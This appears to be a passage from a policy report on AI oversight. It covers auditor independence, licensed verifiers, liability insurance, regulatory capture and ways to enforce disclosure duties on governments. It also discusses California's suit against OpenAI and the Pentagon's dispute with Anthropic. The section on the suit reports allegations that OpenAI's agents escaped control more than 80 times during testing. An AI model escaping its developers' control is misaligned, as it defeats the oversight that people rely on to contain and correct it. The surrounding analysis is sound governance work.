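Under the White House Accord, each developer hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so an auditor could help design a company's controls and then declare them sound. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter standards, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the accord.

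In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set the outcome it wants, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator. The regulators would compete to find the best methods, and the government would audit them and withdraw the licences of those that fell short. Hadfield and Clark argue that officials can't write technical rules fast enough, and that leaving the rules to industry would take decisions about values away from voters.

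Competition helps only if the government can tell a good firm from a lenient one. Car accidents are common enough that the government could compare firms by counting them, but AI catastrophes may be too rare. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent under a strict firm and 0.2 percent under a lenient one. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be 99 percent under the strict firm and 98 percent under the lenient one, so a clean record would barely help the government tell them apart. It would have to judge the firms' methods, which requires the expertise it was hiring them to provide.

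The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations". Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five such verifiers. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes the developer would typically choose and pay the verifier. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk would lose money by underestimating it.

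Supporters of licensed verifiers have several replies. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which the nonprofit Fathom published before the essay came out, argues that the government's licensing rules should cover conflicts of interest and financial independence. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than the compulsory kind needed for catastrophic risks. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom writer calls verification "an independent crash test of the products", as opposed to an audit of paperwork. Testing products is an improvement, but developers that choose their own verifiers could still choose lenient ones.

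Aviation and financial auditing are awkward models for independent AI oversight. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) cites both in defending the FRONTIER Act, noting that Boeing doesn't decide alone whether its planes may fly and that public companies don't audit themselves. But Boeing's own staff did much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and public companies choose and pay their auditors. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and collapsed the next year. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed, though it picks many audits because they look risky.

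Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They also propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Their four assurance levels describe how much an audit can establish. At level 1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, which Brundage and colleagues want for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4, and only a level 4 audit could rule out serious deception. Readers also need to know who hired the auditor, because an auditor who sees more can still leave things out.

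A post by the Institute for Law and AI gives the best argument for the insurance proposal, using an analogy to fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from it than any one owner does. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. An insurer also has little reason to prevent losses above its policy limit, and losses from the worst AI accidents would exceed any limit.

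Another option is for the government to assess developers itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. They would be more independent of developers but more exposed to pressure from politicians. Licensing private verifiers does not remove that exposure, because the licensor can be a government body too. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given the licensing role to CAISSI, under its old name.

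| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Nobody named |
| Licensed firms (Hadfield and Clark) | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government |
| Compulsory insurance (AI Frontiers) | Insurer | Insurer, from premiums | Insurer, which bears the losses |
| Government assessors | Government | Taxpayers | Legislature and courts |
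| Gujarat trial (Duflo and colleagues) | Lottery | Central pool | Random rechecks |

Anthropic has come closest to proposing the Gujarat model. Its June 2026 framework would have each developer hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. According to The Decoder, a rating and assignment system would discourage "evaluator shopping". A law could go further by charging every large developer a levy and choosing the auditors at random.

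### The dispute over Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each developer, limits on using AI to build better AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) details the proposal, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one and government authority to block training or releases.

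David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His argument resembles Stigler's. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 20 percent of revenue at a company with sales of $100 million, and 0.1 percent at one with sales of $20 billion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slowdown.

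The strength of the charge depends mostly on which companies a law would cover. If it copied California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the same $20 million would cost a covered company at most 4 percent of its revenue, and most startups would pay nothing. But some safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and a law with that threshold could exempt the companies that make them.

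Amodei's position on other laws also counts against the charge. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking a comfortable monopoly would usually ask for the opposite. But a month earlier, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Legislators should therefore judge the company by the text it supports when a bill comes to a vote.

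Sacks's criticism leaves out capture by politicians, and the plan may be more vulnerable to that. A government that can block training can also threaten to do so when a company displeases the president. But if the government lacked that power, companies would decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to train. A law could reduce the risk of political abuse by requiring officials to base each order to block training on a test result from an auditor that neither they nor the company chose.

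The embedded evaluators raise the problem that Segarra met at Goldman Sachs. Anthropic has begun working with some, and Amodei has promised that the company will not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators who go to the Friday drinks "really become part of the company", and the law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, normally moves them to another post within seven years. AI evaluators could rotate every few months, though each newcomer would need weeks to learn how the company works.

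### Warning signs that outsiders can measure

Outsiders can rarely prove capture, but they can look for patterns that would be surprising without it.

| Warning sign | Likely source of pressure | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results cluster just inside a limit | Industry | Published scores, compared with repeat tests | Developers aim for the limit |
| An auditor gets most of its income from one developer | Industry | Auditors' accounts | There are few developers |
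| Developers replace auditors after bad reports | Industry | A register of audit contracts | The auditor did poor work |
| Many officials leave for companies they oversaw | Industry | Job histories | Few other employers need their skills |
| Embarrassing reports come out late | Politicians | Dates in a public log | Difficult cases take longer |
| Agency heads leave before their terms end | Politicians | Official announcements | Better jobs elsewhere |
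| Companies that criticise the government face more investigations | Politicians | Enforcement records and public statements | The critics broke more rules |

The Gujarat auditors came under suspicion because their reported readings clustered just below the pollution limit. An AI auditor's reports would deserve the same suspicion if model after model scored slightly below the level at which a developer had promised to stop. Someone would still have to repeat the tests, because the scores could be accurate: a developer may stop improving a safeguard once it is just good enough.

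Publication delays are easier to study if the agency logs each report on the day it is finished. Suppose an agency has published 40 reports, 10 of which embarrassed the government, and the five with the longest delays were all among those 10. If the delays were unrelated to the contents, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2,600. But the embarrassing reports might also have been the most technically difficult, so a journalist who found this pattern should ask for the emails between the agency and the minister's office before alleging interference.

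## Enforcing duties on governments as well as companies

Suppose the journalist gets those emails and they prove that a minister's office held back an embarrassing report for a year. In most countries, nothing further has to happen to the officials responsible, whereas a developer that hid a report from the government could face a fine.

### What a broken duty costs each side

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker set out the usual way to calculate deterrence. A party that weighs its options will break a duty if it expects to gain more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction. If a developer could save $10 million by hiding an incident and had a 20 percent chance of being caught, the sanction would have to exceed $50 million to deter it.

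| Rule | Largest fine | For this developer | Expected fine at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | $120 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million | $0.6 million |

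Only the European fine is large enough. In the two states, hiding a single incident would be profitable even if the authorities were certain to discover it. This comparison understates the state laws, because a prosecutor may count several violations, and customers and investors may also punish the company. A high maximum fine also can't make up for poor detection, since criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity.

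An agency that withholds a report usually faces no fine. Under the American Freedom of Information Act, it may have to release the report and use public money to pay the requester's lawyers. Britain makes it a crime to destroy a record that someone has requested, but the first conviction came only in 2020, fifteen years after the law took effect. In that case, a court fined a town clerk in Shropshire £400 for deleting a recording of a council meeting.

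Tamper-proof logs and whistleblowers raise the chance of detection, but without a formal sanction the only penalty is the harm that exposure itself does. Suppose a bad report would lower a minister's popularity by 10 points, while getting caught hiding it would lower it by 12. The minister does better by hiding the report unless the chance of discovery is above 83 percent, which few oversight systems could reach. If the minister would also lose a job they value as much as 20 points of popularity, that threshold falls to 31 percent. A modest personal sanction can therefore deter hiding as much as a huge improvement in monitoring.

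Government agencies can ignore congressional requests for information that carry no sanction. On October 16, 2026, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about her unanswered oversight requests. Her committee oversees NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that includes CAISI. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), the department had not produced "a single responsive document" or formally answered any of her requests in nearly two years. Lofgren set a deadline of November 6 but, as a member of the minority, could not enforce it with a subpoena. Even a subpoena has limits, because Congress normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute anyone who defies one, and the Justice Department rarely prosecutes officials who are following the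 President's instructions.

### Random audits in Brazil

The best evidence that officials respond to checks that carry consequences comes from Brazilian towns. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and sending auditors to examine how they had spent federal money. It published the findings online and sent them to the media.

In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), the economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied 373 municipalities whose mayors could run again in October 2004. The lottery had sent auditors to some before the election and to others after it, so they could compare equally corrupt mayors whose voters did or did not have the audit results in time. Where auditors found two corrupt violations, publication before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or 17 percent. The loss was about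 11 points greater in towns with a local radio station. In those towns, a clean report raised the mayor's chance by about 17 points.

Ten years later, Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan asked in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* whether mayors also behaved better after an audit. By then the lottery had picked some towns more than once, so they compared towns on their second audit with towns on their first. Corruption was 8 percent lower in the previously audited towns, and those towns were 20 percent more likely to face later legal action, such as a prosecution or a police raid. According to their model, most of the improvement came from fear of consequences other than losing elections, chiefly legal trouble.

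That is a modest effect for an expensive programme, and audits can have side effects. Guilherme Lichand and colleagues found that Brazilian officials under the same programme stole less health money but also spent less of it, and that some measures of public health got worse. Similarly, a testing agency might run fewer tests if it fears its auditors.

Brazil's auditors had the further advantage of working for the federal government, so the towns they audited could not dismiss them or cut their budget. A national AI agency has no higher government to audit it, so courts, legislatures and other bodies at the same level must be able to enforce its duties.

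### Court orders

A court order can make an agency release records much faster than it proposes. In 2021 a group of doctors and scientists asked for the data behind the approval of Pfizer's Covid vaccine. The Food and Drug Administration offered to release 500 pages a month, which would have taken more than 50 years. In January 2022 a Texas judge ordered it to release 55,000 pages a month, and the agency complied.

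Courts are much weaker against an agency that refuses to obey. For a 2018 study, the law professor Nicholas Parrillo searched federal records for cases in which judges considered holding agencies in contempt. Judges were fairly willing to declare an agency in contempt, but when one tried to add a fine or a jail term, a higher court almost always blocked it. Parrillo thinks the declarations still work because officials are ashamed of them. That depends on officials caring what judges think of them and on their superiors not rewarding defiance.

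### Conditions on money

Legislatures can withhold money until a report arrives. In December 2025, Congress withheld a quarter of the travel budget for the defence secretary's office until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. That month, members of those committees watched footage of the most disputed strike, though Congress was also pressing for it in other ways.

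The budget was well chosen, because cutting it inconvenienced the people withholding the video. Cutting CAISSI's $10 million until it published its results would mainly have hurt the testers, who had not made the decision. The officials who ordered the pause might even have welcomed the cut.

An administration can also ignore a ban on spending. In 2014 the law barred the Pentagon from using its funds to transfer a prisoner out of Guantánamo without giving Congress 30 days' notice. That May it sent five Taliban prisoners to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier and told Congress too late. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had illegally spent nearly $1 million, but nobody was prosecuted. The administration argued that waiting would have endangered the soldier's life. That may have been true, but an agency allowed to judge its own excuse can nearly always find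 some emergency.

### Deadlines that run by themselves

Automatic publication removes the need to punish officials for failing to publish records, because they don't have to do anything for publication to happen. The US patent office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, even if the inventor or the office would rather wait. Security officials can block publication of an invention that would help an enemy, but they must issue a separate order each time.

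A disclosure deadline fails if someone in power can postpone it. In 1992 Congress ordered the release of all government records on President Kennedy's assassination within 25 years, unless the President certified that a particular harm outweighed the public interest. When the deadline came in October 2017, President Trump postponed part of the release. President Biden postponed it again, and the government did not release many of the remaining documents in full until March 2025.

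A legislature could require the agency that runs AI tests to deposit each report with the national archive on the day it is finished. After perhaps 90 days, the archive would publish the parts that the law lists as never secret. Only a judge could extend the deadline. The agency could still withhold a report, but a log of the tests it had started would reveal within days that the report was missing.

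### Powers that lapse without a report

A legislature can go further and make an agency's power depend on whether it reports. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a new federal rule cannot take effect until the agency has submitted it to Congress, which then has a limited time to overturn it by a fast-track vote. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on discrimination in car loans without submitting it. The Government Accountability Office later decided that the guidance counted as a rule. Because the bureau had never submitted it, the time limit had not started in 2013, and Congress could still overturn the guidance in 2018, which it did.

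The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, but agencies have failed to submit hundreds of significant rules, mostly without consequence. The act bars judicial review of agencies' actions and omissions under it, and most courts have read this to mean that a company cannot escape a rule because Congress never received it. A similar duty on governments to disclose information about AI would therefore need to let someone ask a court to recognise a breach.

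The War Powers Resolution of 1973 has a different flaw, which is that the President can avoid triggering its deadline. It gives the President 60 days to end a military operation that Congress has not approved, counting from the report required when troops enter hostilities. Presidents have sent many reports but have nearly always worded them so that the 60 days don't begin. An AI law should therefore set deadlines from a date that the agency doesn't control, such as the end of the year. If CAISSI had a legal power to demand access to models, that power could lapse each March unless the agency had published its report for the previous year.

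### Independent commissioners

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, checks how spies and police use intrusive powers such as phone tapping. Agencies must report their own errors, and the commissioner's office inspects the agencies and publishes a yearly report. The errors described include cases where police mistyped an internet address or misread a date, then searched the home of someone with no connection to the crime. The commissioner must tell victims about serious errors that caused them significant harm if doing so is in the public interest.

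The commissioner can embarrass agencies in this way partly because ministers cannot easily retaliate. The commissioner serves a three-year term, and removal requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament, except in cases such as bankruptcy or a criminal conviction. The Prime Minister may cut passages from the yearly report on security grounds, but must consult the commissioner first.

Even so, the system depends heavily on agencies reporting their own failures. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner that it had been storing people's private data without proper safeguards, such as limits on how long the data was kept. Parts of MI5 had known about the problem for years before that. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that MI5 had acted unlawfully, but did not cancel the warrants MI5 had obtained before it told the commissioner.

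American overseers have less protection. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were illegal but refused to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the President could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

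That same January, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance. That left one member, too few to open new investigations or issue official reports. In May a judge ordered two of the three reinstated, but an appeals court suspended that order in July.

Supporters of the dismissals argue that voters elect the President to run the executive branch, and that officials whom the President can't remove answer to nobody. The argument has some force against a commissioner who makes policy, but much less against one who only reports what others have done. A legislature could avoid the constitutional problem by placing the commissioner in its own branch, as Congress did with the Government Accountability Office.

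### Suspending duties between states

Governments can enforce duties on each other by withholding benefits such as access to their markets. In March 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel. The World Trade Organization's judges ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, many from states that President Bush needed to win in the next election. Bush dropped the steel tariffs that December.

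Withholding inspections did not bring Russia back to New START. Threatening to cut off access to chips or to an AI treaty's shared data centre might work better, since a state that broke the rules would probably still want both.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Governments have much stronger tools against a developer. On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

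The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models during testing, assured the public that it was monitoring them closely, and for weeks missed signs that its agents had got out. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and it answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not describe every incident it knew of.

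OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In a statement quoted from CNBC in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. OpenAI has published more about these incidents than most companies would, but voluntary reporting lets it choose which incidents to describe, and Bonta is challenging that choice. No court has yet tested the allegations.

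The complaint relies on California's older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, a defendant would owe at most $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the limit would be $2.5 billion. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either of these maximum penalties. California courts have accepted high counts before. In a suit over pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge found more than 270,000 violations by Johnson & Johnson and imposed $344 million in penalties, which an appeals court reduced to about $302 million.

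The lawsuit came less than four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, whereas Lofgren had waited nearly two years for a formal reply from Commerce. The public also learned from the complaint of more than 80 incidents, so enforcement against a company can inform outsiders even when the underlying reports are confidential. But it reveals little about how the Attorney General chooses whom to sue. If the two sides settle, the judge could require them to publish the terms and the state's reasons for accepting them.

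### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that can punish a company for breaking safety rules can also punish it for being inconvenient. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has become the main American test of the boundary between the two. The dispute is about limits on how the military may use a model, but the government could take the same measures against a company that revealed something embarrassing about the military.

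The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 under a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce those limits technically or see directly how the military used the model. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

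On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company.

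The Pentagon argues that it needs control of its own tools. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. A commander would not want to discover mid-battle that the latest version of a model declines certain orders. Anthropic answers that it never objected to a particular operation, that it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and that the government was punishing it for its opinions.

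Two federal courts have reached opposite results, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from the memo's central claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Lin also thought it strange that Hegseth had proposed to treat the company as essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and concluded that he and Trump had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

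The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

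Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

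The appeals judges had a point about uncertainty, since nobody can fully predict a large model. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. If the concern was that Anthropic would secretly alter the next version, an evaluator acceptable to both sides could test each version before the military installed it. Such testing would address this concern more directly than a ban, and would also apply to suppliers that have never been in a dispute with the Pentagon.

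Retaliation can also deter a developer more than legal fines do. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, or even billions. If so, offending the Pentagon could cost a developer hundreds of times as much as the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. A developer that knew about both a safety problem of its own and the army's misuse of its model would have more reason to keep quiet about the misuse.

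The courts made the government produce its emails and memo, so this use of the power to punish eventually left a record. But the label took effect within days, and the first final ruling came six months later. A law could require officials to file their reasons with a court before penalising a developer, and give the developer a hearing within, say, two weeks. In a real emergency, the penalty could start immediately but end after those two weeks unless the judge extended it.

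### Should a company's duties lapse if the regulator breaks its own?

A blunter remedy would release developers from their duties whenever the regulator breached its own. For example, a developer could stop filing incident reports if the state failed to publish its yearly summary. This would give rich and well-informed companies a reason to watch the regulator closely. It would also create a sanction for agencies, which now face none, because officials who wanted the filings would have to meet their own duties.

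The US Paperwork Reduction Act already enforces a duty on government agencies on a small scale. Under the Act, the government can't penalise anyone for ignoring a federal form that lacks a valid approval number from the White House budget office, which gives agencies a strong reason to get their forms approved. But courts have refused to apply this rule to duties that Congress wrote into a statute, so people must still file tax returns even if the form lacks a valid number.

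Treaty law also lets a state suspend its obligations after a serious breach by the other side. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes an exception for provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. One army's crimes do not entitle its enemy to mistreat prisoners, because the prisoners would suffer for crimes they did not commit.

The same objection applies to AI safety rules, which exist for the public's benefit. If the regulator missed a deadline and developers stopped reporting dangerous incidents, the public would lose both the regulator's summary and the developers' reports. A captured regulator might miss the deadline on purpose. If hiding the summary spared officials embarrassment and the lapse saved developers paperwork, both would benefit and neither would have a reason to complain. An administration that disliked a safety law could also suspend it without a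 legislative vote by failing to publish the summary.

Developers should therefore keep their duties, but a regulator that breaches its own could lose the right to collect fines for late paperwork until it publishes. It would keep the power to act on an immediate danger. The law could also require disclosure directly from developers. If California's emergency office missed the date for its yearly summary, each developer would have to publish the basic facts of its own incidents, leaving out anything dangerous or secret. Companies would much rather appear in an anonymous summary, so they would press the office to publish on time. If it still refused, the public would get more detail than the summary would have contained.
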